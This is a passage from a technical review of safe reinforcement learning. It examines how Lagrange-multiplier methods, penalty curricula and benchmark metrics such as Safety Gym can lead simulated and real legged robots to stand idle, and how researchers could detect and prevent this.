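Swings in cost do not by themselves show that an agent stops working. That would take measurements of λ and of the return in the same runs, and Stooke and colleagues provide the clearest ones. In Doggo's button-pressing task, with a cost limit of 200, they compared a standard multiplier at $K_I$ = 0.001, the same multiplier with proportional control, and a standard multiplier at $K_I$ = 0.1. They plotted the multiplier as

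$$u = \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

because, like Bohez and colleagues, they used weights that sum to one, here 1 − *u* on the reward and *u* on the cost. The task therefore almost drops out of the policy update when λ is high: at λ = 99, the reward has a weight of 1%.

With the fast multiplier, *u* jumped between its two extremes during the first 500 updates, so the robot learned almost only to avoid cost in some updates and almost only to earn reward in others. The cost stayed under control, but the long-term return was lower than with proportional control. Stooke and colleagues attribute the lower return to the fluctuations. The comparison supports them, since proportional control kept *u* fairly steady, controlled cost well and kept a high return. The paper does not report that the robot came to a stop with the fast multiplier.

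*Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* does report complete collapse, but in agents with fixed penalty weights. The experiments limited the average motor torque of several simulated robots to 25% and compared a multiplier with fixed weights. Two of the robots are shown here.

| Weight on torque | HalfCheetah: torque | HalfCheetah: reward | Ant: torque | Ant: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.8% | 2989.5 | 36.7% | 1313.1 |
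| 0.1, fixed | 13.9% | −0.4 | 16.6% | 1012.2 |
| 100, fixed | 13.9% | −2.4 | 16.7% | 957.2 |
| multiplier | 26.7% | 1547.1 | 15.2% | 1031.5 |

With a fixed penalty weight of 0.1, the HalfCheetah runner made no progress and used little more than half the permitted torque. With a multiplier that started at zero, it ran but slightly exceeded the torque limit. This result fits the paper's suggestion that a large early penalty may lead an agent to focus only on the constraint and settle in a local optimum. But the multiplier rose in very small steps and may never have reached 0.1 during the million training samples, so this experiment does not show what happens when a multiplier gets too high.

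The ant's scores are harder to interpret. In the standard version of this task, an ant earns 1 point for every step it survives, up to 1,000 steps, so an ant that stood still would score close to 1,000. The ant with the multiplier scored about that much and used far less torque than it was allowed. It may have been standing still, but the paper does not report its speed.

No result described here shows both a high multiplier and a robot confirmed to be standing still at the same time. The claim that a multiplier can cause complete inaction is an inference, based on the fact that fixed weights of the same size have caused it and that a multiplier acts on the policy at each moment just as a fixed weight would. The inference is strongest when the cost limit is close to zero, because λ can then stay high for a very long time.

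### Correcting violations without building up the multiplier

If a long violation leaves behind a large λ, one remedy is to end violations sooner by other means. The method in *CSPO* adds a temporary correction while the cost is above the limit, so that the policy responds to an effective multiplier of

$$\lambda_{\text{eff}} = \lambda + \alpha\, w\, \max(0, g), \qquad w = \frac{1}{\lVert \nabla g \rVert^2 + \varepsilon}$$

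Here *g* is again the excess cost, α is a number between 0 and 1, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The weight *w* comes from assuming that cost changes linearly with the policy's parameters near the current policy. The smallest step that brings the policy back to the limit then has length g/‖∇g‖. For a given excess cost, this step is shorter where cost changes steeply and longer where it changes slowly. The correction is meant to remove a fraction α of the violation, and it is zero once the cost is within the limit.

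The ordinary multiplier still follows the standard update, with the same asymmetry, but it has less excess violation to accumulate. If the correction shortened the novice's ten updates of excess violation to three, λ would need 147 idle updates to recover instead of 490. The correction would not help an agent that is already idle, because it would be zero.

The researchers compared the new method with eleven others on nine tasks, with five seeds each and a cost limit of 25. On PointGoal, where a point robot moves to a series of goals, the new method earned a return of 23.8, against 21.8 for a standard multiplier and 6.4 for a PID multiplier. The PID robot's average cost was 25.1, about the full limit, whereas a robot that stays put would normally have a cost near zero, so it had not consistently frozen. On HalfCheetah, the PID multiplier earned the highest return of the three, with 2,798,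 against 2,008 for the new method and 1,841 for the standard multiplier. This large reversal suggests that the PID gains suited some tasks and not others.

*CSPO* also measures the return during recovery. On three locomotion tasks, the new method took about 2 to 7 epochs (rounds of data collection and updating) to get back within the limit, and the agent kept at least 99% of its return. The agents recovered by adjusting their gait rather than giving up walking. But the paper measures the frequency of violations only after the first 30% of training, which leaves out the period when an inexperienced agent would be most likely to abandon its task.

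In a test on PointGoal, larger values of α brought the cost down faster but temporarily lowered the return. The researchers used 0.85 for locomotion, where they expected sudden, large violations, and 0.3 for navigation. They also propose setting α to the size of the violation divided by the cost limit, capped at 1. With a limit near zero, almost any violation would set α to 1, the full correction.

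### Tightening the cost limit gradually

A designer can also begin with a looser limit. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, borrowed a technique called active disturbance rejection control. The multiplier no longer compares the cost with *d* but with a moving target *r*(*t*), which starts at the agent's current cost and slides smoothly down to the limit. If the cost is not changing at the start, the target is

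$$r(t) = d + (J_0 - d)\,(1 + c_r t)\,e^{-c_r t}$$

where $J_0$ is the initial cost and $c_r$ sets the speed. For the novice, with an initial cost of 0.5 and $c_r$ = 0.1, the target is 0.37 after 10 updates and 0.03 after 50, if time is counted in updates.

The schedule reduces the asymmetry early in training. If the novice goes idle at update 10, its cost is 0.37 below the target, and the running total falls 37 times as fast as it would with a fixed limit of 0.01. The schedule resembles a penalty curriculum, but it depends on the number of updates rather than the agent's skill. By update 50, even a novice that still fails half its attempts faces almost the full asymmetry.

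The second part of the method, an *observer*, uses recent costs to estimate how much of the change in cost comes from noise and shifts in the policy, so that the multiplier can compensate. Once *r* has settled at *d*, the formula for λ contains the same three terms as a PID rule, with gains tied to one another. The method is still new in that it sets one of these gains itself from the costs it observes, which leaves the designer less to tune.

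In one test, a simulated racing car had to reach a series of goals. The table gives the results for PPO, including versions with one component removed.

| Multiplier | Share of training above the limit | Average excess cost | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84% | 30.2 | 53.4 |
| PID | 79% | 23.9 | 46.4 |
| ADRC without the moving target | 65% | 14.0 | 36.4 |
| ADRC without the observer gain | 54% | 15.2 | 34.7 |
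| Full ADRC | 33% | 5.8 | 21.2 |

Although the moving target allows early violations, removing it nearly doubled the time spent above the final limit. Tightening the target more slowly also tended to work better, with the car above the limit 33% of the time at $c_r$ = 0.1 and 63% at 0.25. These figures come without any measure of spread, but the full method averaged 47%, plus or minus 22 points, in the main comparison, so the exact sizes of the differences are uncertain.

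The table contains no returns, and a car that never moved would have scored better than every row in it. Zhang and colleagues describe the rewards as competitive, and they give final scores for a simulated swimmer. With TRPO, an older relative of PPO, the swimmer's reward rose from 28.7 under a PID multiplier to 36.3 under ADRC, while its cost fell from 21.3 to 19.0. With PPO, the reward fell slightly, from 30.1 to 29.4, and the cost fell from 22.4 to 16.8. In the swimmer task, then, the lower cost did not come from inaction. The experiments are good evidence that the method reduces swings in cost, but they do not test whether it keeps agents active when they would otherwise have gone idle.

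### Forgetting old violations

The running total remembers every violation equally, however long ago it happened. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints*, point out that it grows rapidly when the limit is tight and the first policy is unsafe, which is the situation of the novice. They replace it with a weighted average,

$$I \leftarrow I + w\,(\Delta - I)$$

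in which old violations fade. With *w* = 0.1, an average that has built up over a long violation at a cost of 0.5 returns to zero after 38 idle updates, whether the violation lasted for 100 updates or 1,000. The ordinary total would need 4,900 idle updates after the first and 49,000 after the second. (The paper's algorithm listing differs from this equation and lets the average only rise, in which case it would never recover at all.)

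This multiplier is an average of past excesses in which older ones count for less, so it stays above zero only if the cost has recently been above the limit. It therefore cannot by itself hold an agent exactly at the limit, because the penalty fades unless violations continue or recur.

The researchers tested the change on a car-driving task with a cost limit of 25. With the ordinary PID rule, the car often exceeded the limit and its reward was highly erratic. With only proportional control, its reward was poor. With the weighted average, it met the limit and earned a good reward. The researchers attribute the poor reward under proportional control to a lasting error in the controller, but such an error would normally appear as excess cost, since a purely proportional penalty is zero whenever the agent is within the limit. Something else in the training may have lowered the reward.

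### Starting value, step size and cap

OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, the documentation of a widely used software library, warns that a large initial λ or a large step size may leave the agent with a low reward, while small values may let it break the constraint. In the worked example, if λ starts at 20, the novice does best to idle from the start. When *d* = 0.01, λ takes 1,000 updates to fall to the break-even value of 10 with η = 1, and 100,000 with η = 0.01. Stooke and colleagues started λ at zero. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* also used zero for its walking robots, but used 0.6 for its Mars rover to shorten the early phase of training.

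A step size that works well for one problem may work badly for another. Multiplying all rewards by 10 also multiplies the correct λ by 10, so the same gains act as if they were ten times smaller, while dividing the rewards by 10 makes them act as if they were ten times larger. Stooke and colleagues corrected for this by rescaling the cost part of each policy update to the size of the reward part. In their tests with rewards scaled by 0.1, 1 and 10, learning was then almost identical.

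Tuning is harder with several constraints, because each has its own multiplier and all of them act on one policy. *LOCU* (2026) describes tests of a PID method on such a problem. The method kept costs fairly steady near their limits only in a narrow range of settings, around $K_I$ = 0.001. The wide tolerance to settings that Stooke and colleagues found with a single constraint may therefore not hold with several.

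A cap on λ limits how far it can overshoot and how long it takes to come down. Choosing a cap is hard because the correct multiplier in the worked example rises from 10 to 490 as the agent becomes skilled. A cap low enough to keep an unskilled agent at its task would be too low to make a skilled one respect the limit. A cap that rises as the agent improves would avoid this, but would allow more violations early on.

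Caps can also produce abrupt switching. For a fixed policy, the expression that λ minimises is linear in λ, so its exact minimum is at zero if the cost is below the limit and at the cap if the cost is above it. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call this a bang-bang response. A multiplier with a very large step size behaves almost this way, much like the fast multiplier in Doggo's button-pressing task. Their alternative finds λ by a numerical search on a nonlinear objective, so λ can fall between zero and the cap. It met the average cost limit in all six of their test settings.

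## Benchmark scores, and what they hide about idle agents

Stooke et al., Mani et al. and McCarthy et al. all ran tests on Safety Gym, the suite that Ray et al. released in 2019. Its published scores cover 18 environments, more than any experiment described so far, but none of its metrics records whether a robot moved.

### Robots, tasks and metrics

Safety Gym has three simulated robots. Point turns and drives in a plane, Car has two independently driven wheels, and Doggo walks on four legs. Each robot has three tasks: reaching a series of goals, pressing a series of buttons, and pushing a box to a series of goals. Every task comes in three versions, with no dangers, some or many, which gives 18 environments with constraints and 9 without. The simulator rearranges the objects before every episode so that robots cannot memorise a route.

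The robot has to keep out of circular danger zones on the ground, called hazards. Depending on the task, it must also avoid fragile vases, fixed pillars, wrong buttons or moving objects called gremlins. Each unsafe step has a cost of 1. The robot earns a separate reward for getting closer to its target, plus a bonus for reaching it.

Ray and colleagues recorded the average return per episode, the average cost per episode, and the *cost rate*, which is the total cost over all of training divided by the number of steps. They tested five algorithms with a cost limit of 25 and three seeds per environment. PPO and TRPO ignored the cost, while the other three tried to respect the limit. To average over environments, they divided each score by PPO's. For violations they counted only the cost above the limit:

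$$\bar{M}_c = \frac{\max(0,\; J_c - d)}{J_c^{\text{PPO}} - d}$$

If PPO's cost is 75, for example, a violation of 0.026 means a cost of 26.3.

| Algorithm | Return | Violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |

The two algorithms with a Lagrange multiplier came close to the limit but earned only a quarter to a third of PPO's return. Ray and colleagues tuned the settings by hand and caution that better results may be possible.

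### One average, several behaviours

A return of 0.24 could come from careful robots that earn a quarter of PPO's return everywhere, or from robots that attempt the task and do it badly. It could also come from a mixture in which a quarter of the robots match PPO and the rest stand still.

PPO-Lagrangian scored 0.348 with the Point robot, 0.373 with Car and 0.0 with Doggo, while TRPO-Lagrangian scored 0.565, 0.374 and 0.054. The overall averages therefore combine wheeled robots that did part of their task with a walking robot that achieved almost nothing. Doggo could do more, since it earned high returns when trained without constraints.

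Doggo is the most likely case of inaction in these results, but its scores do not prove it. The 0.0 is an average over 18 runs and may combine gains with losses. The average violation was 0.021. Because the formula counts any cost below the limit as zero, at least one run must have ended with a cost above 25, which a robot standing in a safe spot would not incur. Ray and colleagues also designed Doggo so that random actions would keep it upright and moving, so a Doggo that had learned nothing would still wander into hazards.

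The cost limit may have been part of the difficulty. Stooke and colleagues kept a high return on Doggo's button task with a limit of 200 instead of 25.

### How a parked robot would rank

Ray and colleagues rank every agent that satisfies the cost limit above every agent that violates it. Of two agents that satisfy the limit, one *dominates* the other if it has a higher return or a lower cost rate and is at least as good on the other measure.

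Suppose someone switches a robot off before training starts, and parking has no cost. Its return, cost and cost rate are all zero. It ranks above CPO, which earned 78% of PPO's return but exceeded the limit. The Lagrangian agents earn more than the parked robot but cannot dominate it, because any unsafe step during training gives them a higher cost rate. On the Doggo environments the parked robot even dominates PPO-Lagrangian, with the same return to the published precision and a lower cost rate. (A robot that *learns* to stand still would rank lower, because its cost rate includes the accidents it had beforehand.)

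The rule makes sense if the limit is a real safety requirement, but it measures progress in learning safe behaviour poorly. Ray and colleagues themselves define progress as improving both return and safety during training and ending with a policy that meets the limit. A robot that stays still would fail that test because its return would not improve.

### Whether parking is free

In the goal and box-pushing environments, the dangerous objects stay where they are unless the robot moves them. Safety Gym's source file *engine.py* also checks that the cost is zero at the start of each episode. A robot that never moves therefore incurs no cost in these 12 environments.

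The six button environments contain gremlins, which move in circles of radius 0.3. The default settings suggest that gremlins don't endanger a robot that stays where it starts, although the beginning of this report suggested they might. The robot starts at least 0.9 units from the centre of a gremlin's circle, so the gremlin stays at least 0.6 units away, and it counts as too close only within 0.2. A robot that drives off and parks elsewhere may still be in a gremlin's way, and individual environments can override the defaults.

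A robot that stays still also avoids penalties under most of the constraints in *CRAX* (2026), a newer suite that limits speed, height, contact between certain limbs and the ground, entry into hazards and departure from a permitted region. If its starting position is safe, it would normally satisfy all five.

*GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) includes objects called ghosts, which slowly move towards the robot. If an algorithm had a low cost only because its robot stood still, its cost should rise when ghosts replace stationary hazards. When the researchers made this change for a point robot, most algorithms kept roughly the same reward, and their costs fell relative to those of an unconstrained agent. This is evidence that standing still was not widespread in that task.

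Staying still is not the best policy in Safety Gym's goal environments, even where it incurs no safety cost. The robot earns reward for moving closer to the goal, and the default settings keep the area around its starting point clear. It could move a short way towards the goal and stop, which would earn more than staying still and also incur no safety cost. This holds even with a cost limit of zero, so a robot that learns to stay still there has failed to learn the task.

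### Returns at and below zero

A robot that reaches no goals has a return equal to its starting distance from the goal minus its final distance. A return of −2 therefore means it ended 2 units farther from the goal than it began. The robot must have moved, but it may still have followed an idle policy. The dangerous objects occupy a limited area, and by default there are no walls, so a robot can avoid them all by driving away.

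*SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) provides the largest collection of such scores here. It compares its algorithm with ten others in the most crowded environments of Safety-Gymnasium, the maintained successor to Safety Gym, using a cost limit of zero and five seeds. The table shows some of the results for the point robot's goal task. The last row is calculated from the rules of the task and was not part of the experiment.

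| Algorithm | Return | Average cost | Episodes with no cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.8 | 42 | 47% |
| SB-TRPO | 2.4 | 18 | 68% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.11 | 17 | 79% |
| RCPO | −0.0003 | 12 | 85% |
| CPO | −1.5 | 9.3 | 86% |
| C-TRPO | −2.5 | 8.7 | 88% |
| Parked robot | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The parked robot does better than CPO and C-TRPO on every measure. Under Ray and colleagues' rule, it would also outrank every trained agent, including SB-TRPO, because none of them met the limit of zero. Across the four goal-reaching and box-pushing tasks, the ten older algorithms had an average return below zero in 25 of 40 cases, although in some of these the gap from zero was within the spread between seeds.

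RCPO, the algorithm from *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, had almost exactly the same return as a robot that never moves. Its robot did move, because about 15% of its episodes contained unsafe steps, with an average of about 80 in each of those episodes. However, these scores come from training, when the algorithm adds noise to the robot's actions. This noise could make a robot drift into a hazard and stay there even if its policy aims to stand still. Test episodes without noise would show whether this happened.

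Wagner and colleagues also investigated why CPO and C-TRPO earned so little reward. When the cost is above the limit, both algorithms ignore the reward and make the update that reduces cost the most. With a limit of zero, any measured violation triggers this. In a task where a car drives in a circle, they measured the angle between each update and the direction that would raise the reward fastest. For CPO and C-TRPO, the angle was mostly around 90 degrees or more, so the updates did little for the reward or lowered it. For SB-TRPO, which requires only 75% of the largest possible cost reduction, it was mostly 60 to 70 degrees. Raising the cost limit to 15 for the older algorithms modestly increased rewards on the harder tasks but made the robots clearly less safe.

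### Benchmarks that pay robots for standing

To avoid giving idle agents credit for safety, Wagner and colleagues calculated a *safe reward*, in which an episode with any violation counts as zero, and highlighted an algorithm's safety score only if its safe reward was positive. This keeps a parked robot's score from being highlighted in tasks where parking earns no reward.

It does not work for the suite's speed-limit tasks. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) describes their reward as a weighted sum of a point for each step the robot stays upright and its forward speed, minus a penalty for effort. Only speeding has a cost; a fall ends the episode but adds none. If the weight on staying upright is 1, a one-legged hopper could earn nearly 1,000 points by balancing on the spot, much like the ant discussed earlier. In Wagner and colleagues'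 results, the hopper earned 860 with SB-TRPO, 880 with CPO and 970 with another algorithm, FOCOPS. These hoppers may have moved forward slowly, balanced on the spot, or hopped quickly and fallen before the end. C-TRPO's hopper earned 4.2 with a perfect safety record, probably because it fell over almost immediately.

Rescaling can also hide poor scores. Zhao and colleagues divided each algorithm's reward by TRPO's, but if any rewards were negative, they first raised them all so that none were. Suppose TRPO earns 10, a parked robot earns 0, and a worse robot earns −2. After adding 2 to each, the parked robot appears to have earned a sixth of TRPO's reward, and the worse one appears to have earned zero rather than a negative reward.

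Without an idle baseline, it is also hard to say what counts as a collapse. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) reports that the VICRL method collapsed completely in one task, with a reward of −14.12, and that the paper's own method avoided this with −3.81. If an idle agent earns zero in that task, both methods did worse than doing nothing.

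Low reward alone is also weak evidence of inaction in *HASARD* (2025), a suite in which agents rely on vision. PPO-Lagrangian often had the lowest reward, and tighter cost limits lowered it further. But its cost stayed close to the limit, which would not happen if the agent were idle and idling incurred no cost. A version with a PID multiplier consistently met the limits and usually outperformed the other algorithms, so the multiplier approach itself did not cause the low rewards.

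### Measures that would reveal an idle agent

The simplest addition is the score of a policy that does nothing, run in the same environments as the trained agents. Researchers should measure it rather than assume that it is zero. For a legged robot, "nothing" has to mean holding a stable posture, since switching off the motors may make it fall. A normalised score can then start from the idle policy instead of from zero:

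$$\text{score} = \frac{J_r - J_{\text{idle}}}{J_{\text{ref}} - J_{\text{idle}}}$$

where $J_{\text{ref}}$ is the return of a competent reference agent. The highest return on the hopper task was 1,400. Measured against that, FOCOPS's 970 looks like 69% of a good performance. If standing earns 1,000, the corrected score is −8%.

The baseline shows only whether an agent achieved more than it would have by doing nothing. To learn what it did, researchers need to record success and movement. The table shows what they could expect to see in a goal task.

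| Behaviour | Goals reached | Distance travelled | Farthest point from start | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parked | none | almost none | very near | none |
| Pacing near the start | none | long | near | low |
| Driving away from the objects | none | moderate | far | low |
| Driving badly | few or none | long | varies | high |
| Driving slowly and carefully | some | moderate | far | low |

Success rate alone cannot distinguish between the first four behaviours, and distance travelled alone would make pacing look like progress on the task. Safety Gym already computes the robot's position at every step to calculate the reward, so recording movement would require little extra effort.

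Researchers should also publish each run separately, because the average may not resemble any of them. On the hopper task, TRPO-Lagrangian completed 60% of its episodes without a violation, plus or minus 50 percentage points over five seeds. Three runs with no violations and two with a violation in every episode would give about the same figures. If an algorithm freezes in 20% of runs, an experiment with three seeds has a 51% chance of including no frozen run, compared with 11% for an experiment with ten seeds.

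## Engineers' reports from walking, navigating and driving robots

An engineer who watches a robot train can see whether it stands still, which most benchmark scores don't show. Several teams that built working legged robots describe what they saw and how they changed the reward.

In *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019) trained a controller in simulation for ANYmal, a four-legged robot weighing about 32 kg, and then ran it on the real machine. They report that low penalties on joint torque and joint speed lead to unnatural motion, while high penalties make the robot stand still. They explain the standing as a good local minimum of the cost when motion carries a high penalty.

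ANYmal also began training close to that minimum. Its network outputs a target position for each joint, and a spring-like controller pulls the joint towards the target, so an untrained network roughly holds the robot upright. Hwangbo and colleagues preferred this to a network that sets torques directly, because with direct torque control the robot falls over in many early trials. The network for Solo12, the small quadruped from the first section, also starts from a standing pose and outputs offsets from it. Fewer early falls make the first data more useful, but the agent starts close to an idle policy and has to learn to move away from it.

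### Penalties that grow during training

Hwangbo and colleagues' remedy was a penalty curriculum. They multiplied every cost term, apart from those that measure the task itself, by a factor *k* that grows with each training iteration *j*:

$$k_{j+1} = k_j^{\,0.997}, \qquad k_0 = 0.3$$

Because *k* is below 1, raising it to a power slightly below 1 makes it slightly larger. It reaches 0.41 after 100 iterations, 0.76 after 500 and 0.90 after about 810. Hwangbo and colleagues chose the starting value so that the robot would not tend to stand still early in training, and they advise designers to tune it by watching the first hundred iterations.

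The real ANYmal reached 1.5 m/s, 25% above its previous record. The robot still ran when the penalties were close to full strength at the end of training, which fits freezing as a local optimum better than freezing as the result of a misspecified reward. However, the paper does not compare training with and without the curriculum. Its ablations (experiments that remove one component at a time) concern the motor model.

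Aractingi and colleagues adopted the idea for Solo12, with a factor that starts at zero and rises in a straight line to one:

$$r = r_{\text{vel}} - k\, r_{\text{pen}}$$

Here $r_{\text{vel}}$ rewards the robot for matching the commanded velocity and $r_{\text{pen}}$ is the sum of all the penalties. The researchers compared training with and without the curriculum. Total reward differed, as mentioned earlier, and their plots of the separate reward terms show that robots trained without the curriculum kept their penalties low but followed the commanded velocity poorly, as robots that move too little would.

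Robots that had the penalty curriculum but trained on rough ground from the start showed the same pattern, so heavy early penalties are not the only cause. Rough ground presumably makes robots fail more often early in training, and in the break-even formula a high failure rate has the same effect as a high penalty.

#### How fast the penalties can rise

The worked example shows why a curriculum helps and how it can fail. A success earns 10 points and a failure costs 100. If the designer applies only a fraction *k* of the penalty, attempting beats idling as long as

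$$k < \frac{R(1-p)}{pP} = 0.1\,\frac{1-p}{p}$$

| Failure rate | Value of an attempt at the full penalty | Largest fraction at which attempts pay |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −45 | 0.10 |
| 30% | −23 | 0.23 |
| 20% | −12 | 0.40 |
| 10% | −1 | 0.90 |
| 2% | +7.8 | 1 (full penalty) |

A starting penalty fraction of 0.3 would leave this untrained robot idle, so the value used for ANYmal may not suit other robots. Starting at zero avoids having to choose a value, but the robot then first learns to move in any way that earns the task reward, including ways it must later unlearn. When Aractingi and colleagues trained Solo12 on velocity alone, it followed commands very well but scored very low under the full set of penalties.

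Suppose that the failure rate falls in a straight line from 50% to 9% over 300 attempts, as in the earlier discussion of exploration bonuses. If the fraction rises steadily from zero to one over the same 300 attempts, it exceeds the largest workable value at about the 37th attempt, when the robot still fails 45% of the time. Attempts then lose points, so the robot makes fewer of them and goes back to standing. A steady rise avoids this only if it takes about 630 attempts or more, over twice as long as the learning.

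The danger is greater when the schedule follows training iterations, as it did for ANYmal and Solo12. An idle robot gains no practice, but its iterations still count, so the fraction keeps rising and makes the break-even point harder to reach.

A curriculum also cannot fix a reward that makes idling the best policy. With a full penalty of 1,000, even the expert in the worked example goes back to idling once the fraction passes 0.49.

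#### A penalty sweep on Solo12

Aractingi and colleagues also varied the weight on one penalty, power loss, and tested each robot at a commanded speed of 1.5 m/s.

| Weight on power loss | Power (W) | Velocity error (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.7 | 0.079 |
| 1 | 13.7 | 0.092 |
| 4 | 10.2 | 0.145 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 0.198 |
| 20 | 5.5 | 0.275 |

Solo12 lost accuracy gradually, whereas the Minitaur went from a fast run to a standstill between two neighbouring penalty weights. The Solo12 paper describes training as failing above a weight of 10, yet the robot in the last row of results was still moving at about 1.2 m/s or more. It is unclear whether the curriculum explains the difference between the robots, because they differ in too many other ways and nobody repeated the Solo12 sweep without it.

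The shape of the task reward matters too. Solo12's velocity reward is proportional to

$$e^{-\lVert v_{\text{cmd}} - v\rVert^2}$$

where *v* is the robot's velocity and $v_{\text{cmd}}$ the command. A robot that stands still under a command of 1.5 m/s earns 11% of the maximum, but under a command of 0.5 m/s it earns 78%. Training began with slow commands and gradually moved to faster ones, so at first standing was almost as good as walking even with no penalties at all. A designer who sees a robot standing early in training should check for this before lowering any penalty.

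### Paying for arrival only at the end

Rewarding a robot for its speed at every moment forces it to keep moving, even where it would do better to slow down before a jump. *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End*, by Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues, therefore rewards ANYmal only for where it is at the end. Each episode lasts 6 seconds and the target is 1 to 5 metres away. During the last second the robot earns

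$$r_{\text{task}} = \frac{1}{1 + \text{distance}^2}$$

and before that it earns nothing for the task. Penalties for joint torque, joint acceleration, collisions, abrupt actions and hard footfalls apply throughout. The idea is that the robot can choose its own route and gait to reduce these penalties without losing any task reward.

One robot learned to wait and then run at the last moment because of discounting, which makes a penalty count for less the later it comes. Penalties are larger while the robot walks, and the reward arrives at the same time no matter when it sets out, so the robot gains by postponing the walk.

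An invented example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose a robot takes 50 control steps per second and the discount factor is 0.99 per step, so each second of delay shrinks any reward or penalty to about 61% of its size. Being at the target after 5 seconds earns the robot 10 points. Walking there takes 2 seconds and loses it 1 point per second, and standing still loses it nothing.

| Plan | Discounted penalty | Discounted reward | Return |
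|---|---|---|---|
| Walk at once, then stay at the target | 1.61 | 0.81 | −0.79 |
| Wait 3 seconds, then walk | 0.36 | 0.81 | +0.46 |
| Wait 4 seconds, then run for 1 second at a cost of 2.5 points | 0.33 | 0.81 | +0.48 |
| Never move | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The run incurs a larger total penalty than the walk before discounting, but it has the highest return because the whole penalty comes late, when discounting shrinks it. Walking immediately has a lower return than never moving, although it would score 8 points without discounting. The robot can time its run because its inputs include the time remaining. Without that input, it might have learned to stay where it was.

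A discount factor closer to 1 would weaken the incentive to wait, but the learning algorithm needs a factor below 1 to stay stable. Rudin and colleagues instead added a *stall penalty* of −1, multiplied by a small weight, which applies whenever the robot moves slower than 0.1 m/s while more than half a metre from the target. In the invented example, a penalty of about 0.63 points per second of waiting is enough to make leaving at once the best of the four plans.

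The stall penalty does not apply to a robot that circles at 0.2 m/s far from its target, so it penalizes standing still but not every idle policy. With this penalty, all four plans in the example also have negative returns, which gives a robot an incentive to end the episode early by crashing if it can. Rudin and colleagues give the task reward only to robots that have not crashed, which counters that incentive if the reward is large enough.

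A reward that comes only at the end is also hard to find by chance. Rudin and colleagues added a temporary exploration bonus for moving toward the target, which is the same whether the robot lurches slowly or runs. They removed it once the task reward reached half its maximum. The bonus therefore lasts as long as the robot is unskilled, unlike one that fades with the number of attempts.

The finished policies crossed much harder ground than policies trained to follow a velocity. In simulation, at a success rate of 95%, they jumped gaps of 1.2 metres instead of 0.15 and climbed out of pits 0.95 metres deep instead of 0.1. These results are good evidence for the new task reward as a whole, but none of the comparisons removes the stall penalty, so its contribution is unknown. Rudin and colleagues also warn that their method is less stable and that changing the random seed can make a training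 run fail. They do not say how often this happened or what the failed robots did.

### A robot that pays for stalling and for collisions

He, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Agile But Safe*, used a similar reward for a Unitree Go1, a small quadruped that has to run among obstacles. The robot earns most of its reward for being at the goal in the last one or two seconds. It loses 100 points for each step with an unwanted collision and 20 for each step of stalling. He, Zhang and colleagues state that they included the stall term to penalise waiting.

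The stall penalty applies only when the robot is static, more than 2 metres from the goal, and facing more than 105 degrees away from it. A robot that stands still while looking towards the goal incurs no stall penalty, but it misses out on a reward for speed. This reward is 10 points per step multiplied by the forward speed as a share of 4.5 m/s. The robot therefore earns 6.9 points per step at its top speed of 3.1 m/s, and none when it stands still away from the goal.

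The collision penalty is small relative to these rewards. One step of collision cancels about 15 steps of running at top speed. In the last second of an episode, a robot standing correctly at the goal earns about 115 points per step before minor deductions, which outweighs one step of collision. With a penalty this small, the robot has little reason to stay put, but the reward alone does not make it safe.

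He and colleagues therefore added the remaining safety measures after training the running policy. They recorded 200,000 simulated episodes of the policy and trained a second network to predict when it would fail to reach its goal without a collision. If the prediction passes a threshold, a recovery policy takes over. The system then searches for a velocity that brings the robot as close as possible to the goal while keeping the predicted risk acceptable, so the robot switches to a safer movement but doesn't necessarily stop.

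He and colleagues criticise Lagrangian methods for often enforcing the constraint before learning has converged, which hinders exploration and lowers returns. They avoid this by imposing the strict requirement only once the agent is no longer a novice. This order would be reckless on a real robot, because the agent collides with things while it learns to run, but it suits a simulator, where they did all of their training.

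### Devices in robots from 2025 and 2026

Penalty curricula are still in use, and newer versions tend to adjust the penalty to the robot's performance instead of following a fixed schedule. In *GeCCo*, Atanassov, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained ANYmal to place its feet on a sequence of targets. The penalty weight for wrong or broken footholds starts at zero and grows by 0.25 with each difficulty level. A robot moves up a level when it completes at least ten stages of its footstep plan in an episode, and down when it completes fewer than five.

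This rule addresses the problem with the schedule in the worked example. If the penalties rise too fast and the robot goes back to standing, it completes no stages, drops a level and faces lighter penalties. Bohez and colleagues' multiplier on the speed requirement works similarly, although GeCCo's rule changes the penalties in fixed steps and has no target speed.

GeCCo also ends an episode if the robot has not advanced to the next stage within 8 seconds. The reward gives 10 points per step for staying alive and up to 10 more for holding the right body height, so without the time limit a robot could collect both by standing still until the episode ended. Atanassov and colleagues say only that their rules for ending episodes make the policy safe to deploy and help it learn. They tested the effect of removing several other components, but not the penalty curriculum or the time limit.

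Bohlinger and Peters (2026), in *Shape Your Body*, trained single policies to control up to 50 different simulated robots with two, four or six legs. They multiply all 19 penalties by a coefficient that starts at zero and rises with performance. They also set the reward for a step to zero if the penalties would make it negative, and then add a small bonus for staying alive.

In the worked example, a floor of this kind would make a failure worth 0 instead of −100. An attempt by the novice would then be worth +5, so idling would no longer be the better choice. But the floor also removes most of the incentive to become safer, because the slope of the return with respect to the failure rate shrinks from −110*q* to −10*q*, where *q* is the probability of an attempt. Once the penalties on a step have cancelled its reward, further damage on that step does not lower the reward. The description of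 the reward does not connect either device with standing still, so it is evidence that both are in current use but does not establish the reason.

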